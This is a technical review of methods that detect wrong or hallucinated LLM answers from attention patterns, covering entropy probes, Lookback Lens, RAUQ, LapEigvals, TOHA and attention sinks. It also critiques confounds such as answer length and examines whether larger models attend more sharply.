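To find out where the signal comes from, van Dijk removed groups of heads from the probe's inputs and retrained the probe, without changing the language model. The results are again for Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA.

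| Inputs to the probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All heads | 0.858 |
| Without the 5 most influential heads | 0.857 |
| Without the top 10 | 0.853 |
| Without the top 20 | 0.862 |
| Without the top 50 | 0.872 |
| Without early layers | 0.849 |
| Without middle layers | 0.844 |
| Without late layers | 0.862 |
| All heads, maximum over tokens instead of mean | 0.795 |

Removing the 50 most influential heads did not weaken the prediction, so the remaining heads must carry much the same information. The middle layers matter slightly more than the others, though removing them lowered the score by only 0.014. Van Dijk concludes that the signal depends most on these layers. Ostmeier and colleagues likewise found the most influential layers around the middle of the network, at 33% to 57% of its depth on average.

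This redundancy makes the heads selected by a lasso probe harder to interpret. If two heads carry nearly the same information, the penalty tends to keep one and drop the other, and small changes in the data can reverse the choice. Van Dijk lists 71 selected heads across the three models. Only nine appear for more than one dataset, and none for all four. The most widely selected, head 2 in layer 31 of Mistral, appears for three. This variation across datasets may partly reflect real specialisation and partly arbitrary selection among near-duplicates.

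No head was selected in all three models either, but this comparison is less informative than it seems, because Van Dijk matches heads by layer and head number. The numbering within a layer is arbitrary, since shuffling the heads along with their matrices would leave the model's output unchanged. Head 8 in layer 14 of Mistral therefore need not do the same thing as head 8 in layer 14 of Llama. Even retraining the same architecture can change what its heads do. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* compared models trained from different random starting points and found that the middle-layer heads were the least stable.

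Either way, a researcher can't reuse one model's list of informative heads for another. The researcher has to build a separate probe for each model, using graded answers from that model.

### Longer answers

Any score that rises with length will predict errors if wrong answers tend to be longer. On four benchmarks, including TriviaQA, *U-Space* (2026) found that the median wrong reasoning trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median correct one, although the distributions overlapped considerably. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how well length alone predicts correctness in eight models. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, the AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.93. Average attention spread had an AUROC of 0.879 on MATH, no better than length alone, though the models and problems weren't identical.

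The association doesn't hold everywhere. On multiple-choice questions, Althoubi found AUROCs for length between 0.52 and 0.80. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted MATH-500 solutions by length and found that accuracy fell sharply among the longest solutions from DeepSeek-R1 but stayed roughly flat for Qwen3. The Qwen3 finding is hard to reconcile with Althoubi's results, which include Qwen3 models. The disagreement matters here because Ostmeier and colleagues got their best untrained results with the Qwen3 models.

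Van Dijk checked whether length and other surface features could predict correct answers. For Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA, generation length had an AUROC of 0.36, raw output length 0.37, the number of digits 0.48 and final punctuation 0.54. Van Dijk describes these as close to chance or weak reverse correlations. But an AUROC of 0.36 becomes 0.64 if short answers are ranked above long ones, and a probe can fit either sign, so length was a moderately good predictor. Its AUROC was still well below the probe's 0.835 to 0.871, so length can't explain the whole result on this dataset.

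GSM8K had no such check, and length could matter more there. Van Dijk stopped each solution after 256 tokens and graded the final number. A solution cut off before its result will almost always count as wrong, so a probe could do well by detecting unfinished solutions. Qwen3-4B's AUROC of 0.945, the highest in the study, may be partly due to this.

The results of Ostmeier and colleagues have a similar weakness. They capped outputs at 768 tokens and removed truncated answers from the training set but not from the test data. Qwen3-8B's reasoning on MedMCQA averaged 505 tokens, and the model got 39% of the questions right, compared with 50% for Llama-3.1-8B and 25% for guessing. At a higher sampling temperature, its accuracy fell to 12%, which is possible only if many outputs contained no valid option. The paper gives no truncation rate and no baseline that uses length alone. A probe that detects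 missing answers is detecting real failures, but those failures have little to do with how sure the model is.

Attention entropy needs to be tested against response length. For any new confidence signal, Althoubi recommends either reporting a length-only baseline next to it or removing the part of the signal that length predicts. In Qwen3-8B's solutions to MATH-500, the number of hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.807. After Althoubi corrected for length, the AUROC fell to 0.474, because long solutions contain more of these words.

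### Wrong answers with sharper attention

The two probe studies appear to disagree about whether attention is more spread out or more concentrated when the model answers wrongly. Ostmeier and colleagues expected it to be more spread out, and on average it was. Van Dijk's main finding is that attention tends to diverge more from uniform for wrong answers, which means it is more concentrated.

Van Dijk reached this result by taking the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles of the divergence for each answer and comparing their distributions between right and wrong answers. Wrong answers had higher values at all three percentiles, and the gap was widest at the 99th. One would expect this pattern if models make mistakes by concentrating attention on a misleading token.

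The two findings are arithmetically compatible, because the average divergence over heads can be lower for wrong answers even when a high percentile is higher. Suppose four heads have divergences of 2, 2, 2 and 2 nats for a right answer and 1, 1, 1 and 4 nats for a wrong one. Attention is more spread out on average for the wrong answer (1.75 nats against 2), but its most extreme head is more concentrated.

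A duller explanation is that both results come partly from length, because the two studies' measures both rise as the text gets longer. Under the model of normally distributed logits with variance $\sigma^2$, a diffuse head has

$$1-\sum_j a_j^2\approx 1-\frac{e^{\sigma^2}}{t}$$

so its spread score rises with $t$. For a selective head, which always attends to the same few tokens, the divergence rises in step with $\ln t$. If wrong answers come at the end of longer texts, the first measure will make them look more spread and the second will make them look more concentrated, even if no head has changed its behaviour. Going from 40 visible tokens to 70 raises the selective head's divergence by 0.56 nats. Van Dijk's own check found that wrong answers on TriviaQA tended to be longer.

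Attention sinks also make extreme divergences hard to interpret. A head that puts all its weight on the first token has the highest possible divergence, $\ln t$, and van Dijk computes the divergence over all positions, including the first. The most extreme values may therefore come from heads that are idle at that moment rather than heads focused on a misleading word. Taking the maximum over tokens instead of the mean lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.858 to 0.795, so extreme values don't seem to be the best way to find errors.

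Van Dijk also reports that extreme divergence occurs mostly at factual words, based on the finding that 73% of the words above the 99th percentile were named entities. But the analysis appears to cover 1,445 generated words, so that group would contain about 15 words, 11 of them named entities. Chance would produce about 10, because trivia answers consist largely of names and 67% of all the words were named entities.

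The results of a third study, *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues, 2026), conflict with those of Ostmeier and colleagues for individual models. It compared right and wrong answers to questions from TruthfulQA and from NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches. Attention was more spread out for wrong answers in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, but did not noticeably change in Phi-4 or Qwen3-32B. In those two models, most heads instead gave more weight to the current token when the answer was wrong. Ostmeier and colleagues found almost the reverse: average entropy was useless as a predictor in Llama-3.1-8B but strong in Qwen3-32B. The studies used different questions and ways of averaging, so even for a single model, the direction found in one setting may not hold in another.

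Heads within a model can also differ from each other. Ostmeier and colleagues traced the heads of the small model OLMo-2-1B through training and coloured each one by the sign of its contribution to the final probe's prediction. The clearest hint that heads oppose each other, though, is in their results for Llama-3.1-8B. A probe trained on the model's 1,024 head values reached 0.879 on TriviaQA and 0.858 on HotpotQA, while the plain average over heads, which loses the information the probe uses, scored 0.536 across the five datasets.

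Cancellation would produce such a gap. If 55 of 100 heads have a spread 0.02 higher in wrong answers and the other 45 have a spread 0.02 lower, the average over heads differs by only 0.002 between right and wrong answers, which random variation could easily hide. A probe can flip the sign of the 45 heads and use all 100. The other possibility is dilution, since a few informative heads would have little effect on an average that includes a thousand uninformative ones. Plotting the difference between right and wrong answers for every head, with its uncertainty, would show which explanation is right. The probe's coefficients alone wouldn't, because a probe may use the small difference between two heads whose spreads rise and fall together by giving them opposite signs.

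### A fixed threshold on the average

The simplest detector based on attention entropy would average it over heads and flag any answer above a fixed threshold. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, tested the average without a probe on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Aiersilan averaged the entropy at the last answer token over the heads of one layer and treated high entropy as a sign of a false answer. The paper reports the best result from the first, middle and last layers.

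| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval-QA | 0.941 | 0.902 | 0.866 |
| Synthetic facts | 0.639 | 0.774 | 0.683 |
| FEVER | 0.686 | 0.580 | 0.609 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.603 | 0.581 | 0.489 |

The score works well only on HaluEval-QA, the one dataset whose prompts included a passage with the evidence. Aiersilan attributes this to attention concentrating on the relevant tokens when the passage supports the answer. This fits the argument that spread attention signals a failed search, which is most plausible when the prompt contains evidence to find.

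The scores measure recognition of false text, not confidence in the model's own output, because Aiersilan ran the models over true and false answers from each dataset instead of having them write their own. Also, the best layer on HaluEval-QA was the first, where each head's query depends only on the last token and its position. A head there can respond to whether the answer's last word also occurs in the passage, but it can't determine whether the answer is true. If false answers more often end in a full stop, for example, that alone could produce a difference.

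A good AUROC on each dataset wouldn't guarantee a threshold that works across datasets. Suppose right answers have an average spread of 0.70 and wrong ones 0.75 on short questions, and 0.80 and 0.85 on long questions. The AUROC is 1 on each set, but a threshold of 0.775 flags every long question and no short one, whether or not the answers are right. Pooling two equally large sets lowers the AUROC to 0.75, because right answers to long questions have more spread-out attention than wrong answers to short ones.

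Other confidence signals have the same problem. They can keep much of their ranking ability on a new model while the old threshold stops working. Althoubi combined six signals, including output entropy and length but not attention entropy, and tested the combination on model families it wasn't fitted to. AUROC mostly held up, at 0.81 to 0.86 in five of six transfers. But a combination fitted to Gemma-3 had an ECE of 0.343 on Olmo-3, compared with 0.097 for one fitted to Olmo-3 itself.

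The direction can also change while the network's weights stay the same. In the same combination, the log-probability of the answer had a coefficient of 0.129 for Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off and −0.176 with it on. With reasoning on, a higher probability for the answer counted as evidence that the answer was wrong, perhaps because the model had already committed to an answer, right or wrong, by the end of its reasoning. The sign did not change in the 32-billion-parameter version.

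Before setting a threshold on attention entropy, it is safer to collect graded answers for each combination of model, task and generation setting, and use them to check whether higher entropy goes with correct or incorrect answers. Needing graded answers removes much of the appeal of the untrained average, which was supposed to work without them.

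## Other attention measures used to detect errors

An attention map is the table of weights that one head computes for a text, with a row for each position. Entropy measures how spread out the weights in a row are, but not which tokens get them. Suppose a model is summarising a document, and two heads each give weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three tokens. Both have an entropy of 1.03 nats, even though the first head attends to tokens in the document and the second to tokens in the summary written so far.

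Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026) describe their entropy probe in *Attention Head Entropy of LLMs Predicts Answer Correctness* and argue that predicting correctness doesn't require knowing where the attention goes. Other researchers have built detectors that use this information.

### Looking back at the source

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, compare attention to the supplied text with attention to the model's own output. For each head and each new token, they compute the lookback ratio

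$$r=\frac{\bar a_{\text{source}}}{\bar a_{\text{source}}+\bar a_{\text{new}}}$$

where $\bar a_{\text{source}}$ is the average weight per prompt token and $\bar a_{\text{new}}$ the average weight per generated token. The two heads above have the same entropy but ratios of 1 and 0. A logistic regression takes the ratios of all heads, averaged over a stretch of text, and predicts whether the source supports that stretch.

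The regression needs labels, so Chuang and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the unsupported parts of 1,000 news summaries and 2,655 answers by LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. After training on the answers, the regression had an AUROC of 0.912 on other answers and 0.853 on summaries.

Those scores are for spans that GPT-4o had already marked as supported or unsupported, but in practice the location of an error is not known in advance. When Chuang and colleagues cut the text into chunks of eight tokens instead, the AUROC was 0.871 on answers and 0.661 on summaries. A classifier using the model's hidden states from layer 28 did better on answers (0.973) but worse on summaries (0.577).

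The ratio also depends on how much the model has written. If a head always gives 80% of its attention to a 1,000-token source, its ratio is 0.04 after the model has written 10 tokens and 0.29 after 100, because the remaining 20% is divided among more tokens. A late passage can therefore appear better supported than an early one, although the head's behaviour hasn't changed.

Lookback Lens partly avoids the need to label answers for every new model. LLaMA-2-13B has 1,600 heads and the 7B model has 1,024, so Chuang and colleagues fitted a linear regression that estimates the smaller model's ratios from the larger model's. With this conversion, the 7B classifier trained on answers had an AUROC of 0.735 on the 13B model's summaries, compared with 0.840 for a classifier trained on the 13B model itself.

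They also used the classifier to choose among eight candidate continuations at a time while the 7B model wrote summaries. The share of summaries without unsupported content rose from 49.0% to 58.6%. With classifiers based on hidden states, the share was 47.5% to 48.9% in the same procedure, so the gain didn't come merely from sampling more text.

### Attention to the preceding token

Recurrent attention-based uncertainty quantification (RAUQ) needs no labelled answers. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova et al., 2025) reports that some heads usually attend strongly to the preceding token but do so less when the model makes an error. When asked what Henry VIII is holding in his portrait, Llama-3.1-8B wrote "falcon" instead of the correct answer, gloves and a dagger, and one head's attention to the preceding token dropped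 sharply at that word.

For each layer, RAUQ selects the head with the highest average attention to the preceding token over the answer. It combines this head's weight $a_i$ with the token's probability $p_i$ and the previous token's confidence score:

$$c_1=p_1,\qquad c_i=\alpha p_i+(1-\alpha)\,a_i\,c_{i-1}$$

With $\alpha=0.2$, a token probability of 0.9 and a previous score of 0.9, the new score is 0.76 if the head gives the preceding token a weight of 0.8, and 0.32 if the weight is 0.2. RAUQ averages $-\ln c_i$ over the answer in each middle layer and uses the highest average as the answer's uncertainty.

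Entropy can stay the same when a head's attention to the preceding token drops. For example, a head that puts 0.8 of its attention on the preceding token and 0.2 on the first token has an entropy of 0.50 nats, and swapping the two weights doesn't change it.

Vazhentsev and colleagues suggest that the drop occurs because a model that makes something up relies on general expectations instead of the immediate context. But the drop might also occur wherever an answer introduces new information, whether true or false. Comparing incorrect and correct words in the same position would help to separate these explanations.

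The evaluation ran RAUQ and 15 other methods on the same outputs. The table shows average AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Score | Question answering | Summarisation | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.701 | 0.812 | 0.690 |
| RAUQ | 0.724 | 0.815 | 0.713 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.661 | 0.583 | 0.658 |

The semantic entropy method samples several answers to the same question, groups them by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. It needs no labels, but in Vazhentsev and colleagues' test it increased the running time per question by 450%, compared with 0.3% for RAUQ.

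RAUQ's lead over the average token probability (the geometric mean, which takes no extra computation) is small. Over four models, RAUQ had a mean AUROC of 0.716, compared with 0.710 for the average token probability. The paper's main measure is the prediction rejection ratio, which shows how much discarding the most uncertain answers improves the average quality of the rest. It is 0 for a random order and 1 for the best possible order. For Llama-3.1-8B, RAUQ's ratio averaged 0.413 over twelve datasets, compared with 0.370 for the average token probability.

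RAUQ's performance depends mostly on token probabilities. Without the attention weights, its formula still scored 0.330, while an older attention score that uses no probabilities reached 0.144, even with RAUQ's choice of heads. For instruction-tuned models, Vazhentsev and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.9 and replaced the token's probability with a score based on output entropy. RAUQ then averaged 0.379 over two models, compared with 0.365 for output entropy alone.

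Methods that need no labels have the greatest advantage on unfamiliar data. Across ten datasets, Lookback Lens averaged 0.495 when trained on the dataset it was tested on and 0.166 when trained on the other nine. RAUQ, which needs no training, scored 0.432. Ostmeier and colleagues also found that Lookback Lens lost much of its accuracy on new datasets. It transferred successfully between news summaries and question answering, but that doesn't seem to extend to a wider range of tasks.

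### Attention maps as graphs

LapEigvals treats each token as a point in a network and each attention weight as a link. Its name refers to the eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian, a matrix that mathematicians use to study how well a network is connected. In general, eigenvalues take some work to compute. But the causal mask makes all entries above the diagonal zero, so the eigenvalues are simply the entries on the diagonal. For token $i$ in a text of $T$ tokens, the eigenvalue is

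$$\lambda_i=\frac{1}{T-i+1}\sum_{u=i}^{T}a_{u,i}-a_{i,i}$$

where $a_{u,i}$ is the weight that token $u$ gives to token $i$. This is the average attention that the token receives from itself and later tokens, minus the attention it gives itself.

Entropy describes how each token distributes its attention, whereas these eigenvalues describe how much attention each token receives. For example, with four tokens, one head might have every token attend only to the first. Another might have each token attend only to the one before it, except the first, which attends to itself. The entropies are all zero in both heads, but the eigenvalues are all zero in the first head and −0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0 in the second.

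In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025) trained a logistic regression on up to 100 of the largest eigenvalues from every attention head, using answers that GPT-4o mini had graded. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.889, compared with 0.842 and 0.843 for two other trained attention methods. A text must have at least as many tokens as the number of eigenvalues used per head, so short exchanges can't use the larger numbers of eigenvalues.

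The graph theory turned out to be unnecessary. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) point out in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that the first part of the formula is a standard score for finding attention sinks. They trained a classifier on the largest sink scores alone and compared it with LapEigvals, Lookback Lens and other attention methods on four models and seven datasets. Every trained method used the same type of classifier. The sink scores gave the best results in the vast majority of cases.

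The strongest sink was almost always in the prompt, usually the start marker, but weaker ones were often in the generated answer. This is a problem for the lookback ratio, which counts attention to a start marker as attention to the source, so an idle head can appear to be using the document.

TOHA (topology-based hallucination detector) measures how strongly attention connects an answer to the prompt. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2025) defines the distance between two tokens as 1 minus the attention weight between them and sets all distances within the prompt to zero. TOHA then finds the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every answer token to the prompt, directly or through other answer tokens. The score is this total length divided by the number of answer tokens.

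For example, suppose an answer has two tokens. The first gives a weight of 0.7 to a word in the prompt, so its distance from the prompt is 0.3. The second gives 0.6 to the first answer token and at most 0.2 to any prompt token, so its shortest connection runs through the first answer token, at a distance of 0.4. The distances total 0.7, which gives a score of 0.35 per token. If the first token gave at most 0.1 to any prompt token, it would connect to the prompt through the second token instead, and the score would rise to 0.6.

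TOHA can therefore detect indirect support, which entropy and the lookback ratio miss because they treat each position separately. However, it uses only the strongest links. A token that splits its attention evenly across 100 relevant words in the prompt has a distance of 0.99 from each of them, so it appears almost unconnected to the prompt.

Bazarova and colleagues used 100 labelled examples to choose at most ten attention heads, and found that 50 examples worked nearly as well. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, TOHA had an AUROC of 0.96 for Mistral-7B, against 0.70 for semantic entropy with five sampled answers. Its AUROC was much lower on news summaries, at 0.60.

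Many of the chosen heads were among the model's strongest induction heads, which researchers can identify without graded answers. A version of TOHA that averages over the four strongest induction heads had an AUROC of 0.89 for Llama-2-7B on CoQA, a set of conversations about a passage, compared with 0.90 when graded answers were used to choose the heads. For Mistral-7B, however, the AUROC fell from 0.89 with graded answers to 0.77 without them.

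### Errors about the supplied text and errors of recall

A model can contradict its input text, or it can misstate a fact it should have learned in training. Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, tested whether different methods are better at detecting these two kinds of error. They ran six instruction-tuned models on datasets for each kind and compared sampling methods with several versions of RAUQ. In one version, they replaced attention to the preceding token with average attention to the input. Other versions averaged attention over all earlier tokens, or averaged over heads instead of selecting one.

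Semantic entropy worked best for detecting errors of recall. When a model doesn't know a fact, it tends to invent a different answer each time. The attention versions that averaged over the input or all earlier tokens worked best for errors about the supplied text, where sampling worked poorly. Hajji and colleagues infer that contradictory passages lead a model to give similar answers each time, even when those answers are wrong.

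The gap was large for Qwen-2.5-7B on a part of the FaithEval benchmark whose passages contradict themselves.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.469 |
| Average token probability | 0.504 |
| RAUQ, attention to the preceding token | 0.709 |
| RAUQ, average attention to the input | 0.722 |
| RAUQ, average attention to all earlier tokens | 0.722 |

The last row raises doubts about what the method measures. A head's weights on all earlier tokens add up to at most 1, so with 300 earlier tokens their average can't exceed 0.0033, wherever the head attends. The attention term in RAUQ's formula then almost vanishes, which leaves $c_i\approx\alpha p_i$ for most tokens after the first. If the first token keeps its full probability, as in the original method, an answer of $N$ tokens gets an uncertainty of about

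$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i+\frac{N-1}{N}\ln\frac1\alpha$$

The first part is the ordinary score from token probabilities, and the second depends only on the answer's length. With $\alpha=0.1$, the second part is 0 for a one-token answer, 1.15 for two tokens and 2.07 for ten. Token probabilities alone barely beat guessing on these passages, so answer length could account for much of the improvement.

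The original RAUQ has the same weakness. Suppose a model gives every token a probability of 1 and the selected head always gives the preceding token a weight of 0.5. With $\alpha=0.2$, a one-token answer has an uncertainty of 0 and a ten-token answer 0.88, although the model was certain throughout. Hajji and colleagues didn't test length as a baseline. They also chose $\alpha$ to maximise AUROC on the benchmarks themselves, which gave the RAUQ versions an advantage.

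Other evaluations only partly support the division between the two kinds of error. TOHA, which divides by answer length, also beat semantic entropy on SQuAD, where the passage contains the answer. On TriviaQA, which tests recall, the best sampling method in Vazhentsev and colleagues' comparison had a prediction rejection ratio of 0.583 for Llama-3.1-8B, against 0.522 for RAUQ. But sampling also scored higher on CoQA, with 0.380 against 0.265, even though CoQA supplies a passage. Bazarova and colleagues also found that sampling did better on CoQA with the instruction-tuned version of the model. SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with further samples, had an AUROC of 0.91, against 0.84 for TOHA.

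How well sampling detects errors may therefore depend more on whether the model repeats its mistake than on whether the prompt supplies the facts. Sampling can expose a misreading if the model reads the passage differently the next time, but it can't expose a mistake the model makes every time.

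## Whether larger models attend more sharply

An attention-based detector tuned on one model may not work on a larger one. Larger models supposedly attend more sharply, and if they do, low attention entropy in a large model may reflect the model's size and have little to do with the particular answer.

"Sharper" can mean at least three things:

- A larger share of heads is idle, with most of their weight on the first token.
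- The working heads, which do read the text, pick out relevant tokens more precisely.
- Attention entropy averaged over all heads is lower.

Average attention entropy can fall without any working head attending more sharply. Suppose that at position 1,000 every working head has an entropy of 3 nats and every idle head has 1.02 nats, like the earlier example with 0.9 of its weight on the first token. The average is 2.09 nats if 46% of the heads are idle and 1.46 nats, or 30% lower, if 78% are idle.

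### More heads resting on the first token

The clearest evidence that larger models have more idle heads comes from Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* They compared three sizes of Llama 3.1 on 170 prompts and counted a head as a sink if its average weight on the first token exceeded 0.8. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

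| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Total heads | Sink heads | Other heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 45.97% | about 550 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 64 | 5,120 | 73.49% | about 1,360 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 128 | 16,128 | 78.29% | about 3,500 |

The share of sink heads rises with size in Llama models, mostly between 8B and 70B. The number of other heads also rises, more than sixfold from the smallest model to the largest, so a larger Llama uses more heads even though they make up a smaller fraction of its total.

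*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, from February 2026, reports the same trend in more families. It scores each head by $1-w$, where $w$ is the weight on the first token, averaged over the tokens of 500 GSM8K problems. In GPT-OSS (20B and 120B), LLaMA (7B to 70B) and Qwen (0.5B to 72B), the larger models had lower average scores, and their scores varied more between heads. The paper shows this in heat maps without giving a percentage for each size, so the magnitude of the trend is unclear. The Qwen series also mixes two generations, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, and GPT-OSS has a built-in sink, a learned number in the softmax that takes up weight without adding anything to the output.

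*What are you sinking?* (2025) measured how consistently attention in Pythia models went to a reference token, the word "the". The figure rose from 31.0% to 36.8% to 42.2% as model size increased from 2.8 to 12 billion parameters.

This trend does not hold in every model family. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) compared sizes within five families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT, LLaMA2 and LLaMA3) and found that sinks strengthened with size only in Pythia. Even the smallest Pythia model, with 14 million parameters, had some sinks. In LLaMA2, the share of sink heads was 92.47% at 7B and 91.69% at 13B.

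Part of the disagreement comes from the threshold. Gu and colleagues counted a head as a sink if its average weight on the first token exceeded 0.3, and they used texts of only 64 tokens. By that standard, 99.02% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B are sinks, which leaves larger models almost no room to score higher. If every head's weight on the first token rose from 0.5 to 0.9, Gu and colleagues' measure would stay at 100%, while Barbero and colleagues' would rise from 0 to 100%. But this ceiling can't explain the GPT-2 result, because only 77% of heads were sinks even in GPT2-XL, the largest model in that family.

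Attention that rests on the first token may still affect a head's output. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* tested this by setting the first token's value vector to zero, which removes any contribution from attention to that token. In Qwen3-8B, doing this only in heads with an average first-token weight above 0.75 left the average score on nine benchmarks unchanged (70.38, against 70.36 before). Doing it in every head lowered the average to 64.10, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 75.42 to 50.27. The paper calls the loss negligible, but that is fair only for the other model it tested, Qwen3-14B (66.91 to 65.90).

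Strong sinks seem to get nothing from the first token, but that token can matter in other heads, where $1-w$ then understates the head's contribution. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) also uses value vectors and head outputs, not just attention weights, to decide which heads are inactive.

### Average entropy across sizes

The most direct figures come from *The Deterministic Horizon*, in which the two larger of four models spread their attention slightly more than the two smaller ones. Mean attention entropy is 3.87 bits for Llama-3.1-8B and 4.21 bits for Llama-3.3-70B, or about 15 and 19 effective positions. Mistral-7B has 3.92 bits and Qwen-2.5-72B has 4.18. If more heads attend mainly to the first token in larger models, average entropy should instead fall with size, unless something offsets the effect.

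This is weak evidence about size because the models come from different families or versions. The 70B figure is also hard to reconcile with the sink measurements. Barbero and colleagues found that 73.49% of the heads in Llama 3.1 70B give at least 0.8 of their weight to the first token. If that held for a text of 1,000 tokens, the average entropy could be at most about 4.6 bits, and only if every head spread the rest of its weight evenly. An average of 4.21 bits would require the heads to spread it almost evenly. More likely, the two studies covered different heads, used very different texts or processed the weights differently.

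Attention entropy shows almost no change with size in two Qwen3 models. In *Sparse Growing Transformer*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured normalised attention entropy at the last input token, using 100 examples from each of 11 tasks, and mapped the results by head for each model. The maps for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B look nearly identical. Both models have 28 layers of 16 heads, but the larger one has token vectors twice as long (2,048 numbers against 1,024). The map for LLaMA3.2-1B, which has 16 layers of 32 heads, is different.

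Chen and colleagues conclude that entropy patterns are closely related to the arrangement of layers and heads. They may be right, but the comparison can't establish this, because the Llama model also differs from the Qwen models in its training data and methods. The match between the Qwen models is also odd. Heads have no fixed order, so two models trained independently should not agree head by head. Perhaps the two models share part of their initialisation or training. If so, they are poor evidence of how size affects entropy patterns in unrelated models.

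Small models also have sharply focused heads. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026), in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, measured the entropy of every head in Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 12 billion parameters, on texts of up to 2,048 tokens. To set a cutoff for concentrated attention, they drew $t$ random attention logits with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2\ln t}$, roughly the point where a few tokens begin to dominate the softmax. They then computed the entropy of the resulting weights and averaged it over text lengths.

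All three models had heads below the entropy cutoff, and later layers tended to have lower entropy. Liu and colleagues conclude that concentrated attention is not an artefact of scale. Their result shows that concentrated heads exist at each size, but not whether they become more common as models grow. The researchers also included the first token when calculating entropy, so an idle head that attends mostly to that token counts as concentrated.

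The heads with the lowest entropy are often not the best at picking out relevant words. In Qwen3-0.6B, Chen and colleagues found that heads with consistently low entropy mostly acted as attention sinks or attended to nearby tokens, while heads with consistently high entropy picked out relevant words across the whole text. Switching off the four high-entropy heads hurt the model more on almost every task than switching off low-entropy heads or random heads from the same layers.

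### Are the working heads more precise?

Testing whether working heads become more precise in larger models would require removing the first token, renormalising the remaining weights and comparing entropy across several sizes of one family. No published study appears to have done this. *ProxyAttn* (2025) removed sink tokens and renormalised the weights to compare heads within a model rather than across sizes, and found that different heads still attended to many of the same tokens.

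The nearest substitute is *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2023), which compared attention in LLaMA models of 7 to 65 billion parameters with the eye movements of people reading the same sentences. The study dropped the start marker from the attention maps because the readers never saw it. It then measured how well three fixed patterns could predict a model's attention: attending to the first word of the sentence, to the previous word, or to the current word.

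From 7B to 13B, attention became substantially less predictable from these habits in the deeper layers, but slightly more predictable in the second quarter of the layers. The pattern from 13B to 30B was similar. Attention in larger models therefore seems to depend more on the content of the text. This doesn't necessarily lower its entropy. A head that always attends to the previous word has an entropy of zero. If it learns to move half its weight to a relevant word further back, its entropy rises to 0.69 nats, even though its attention is arguably better placed.

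Gao and colleagues also found that attention in larger models resembled human reading more closely. For native English speakers, the resemblance score, expressed as a percentage of how closely readers resemble one another, rose from 53% for the 7B model to 64% for the 65B model. Some of this gain could come simply from larger models having more heads per layer. The score comes from a regression that predicts eye movements from all the heads in a layer, so more heads give it more predictors.

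Behavioural results are also mixed. *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) measured how strongly a distracting word in the prompt pulls a model towards repeating it. The table shows this pull, in units of the model's output scores, for the smallest and largest Pythia models tested.

| Distracting context | Pythia 410M | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Related to the question | 4.78 | 3.69 |
| Counterfactual | 4.85 | 2.06 |
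| Irrelevant | 2.09 | 2.72 |
| Random | 1.68 | 2.78 |

The larger model was much better at resisting a false statement but more likely to repeat a random word. If its heads had only become better at finding relevant tokens, we would expect all four numbers to fall. But the experiment didn't measure attention, and later parts of the model could have caused either change.

Removing the first token may not be enough to make the missing comparison between model sizes fair. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) searched 500 reasoning traces for other sinks and found them in Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, but not in Qwen3-0.6B or Qwen3-1.7B. If only the first token were removed, the two larger models would still have sinks that lower their entropy, which could make their attention look more precise than it is. Size alone can't explain these extra sinks, because Llama-3.1-8B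 had none.

### What else changes with size

Nobody can enlarge a model without changing something else about it, and several of those changes affect attention by themselves.

From Llama 3.1 8B to 405B, the number of heads per layer quadruples and the number of layers rises from 32 to 126, so comparing these models can't separate the effects of the two changes. The GPT-OSS models allow a closer comparison because both have 64 heads per layer and token vectors of the same length, but they differ in depth and in the number of feed-forward networks that each layer can choose from. Head count also affects the entropy of attention maps averaged across heads, which can exceed the mean entropy of the individual heads by up to 3.47 nats with 32 heads and 4.16 nats with 64.

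**Head dimension**, the length of a head's query and key vectors, limits how finely the head can distinguish tokens. It is 128 at all three sizes of Llama 3.1, but in Pythia it rises from 64 in the 410M model to 128 in the 12B model. None of the comparisons across sizes varies head dimension alone.

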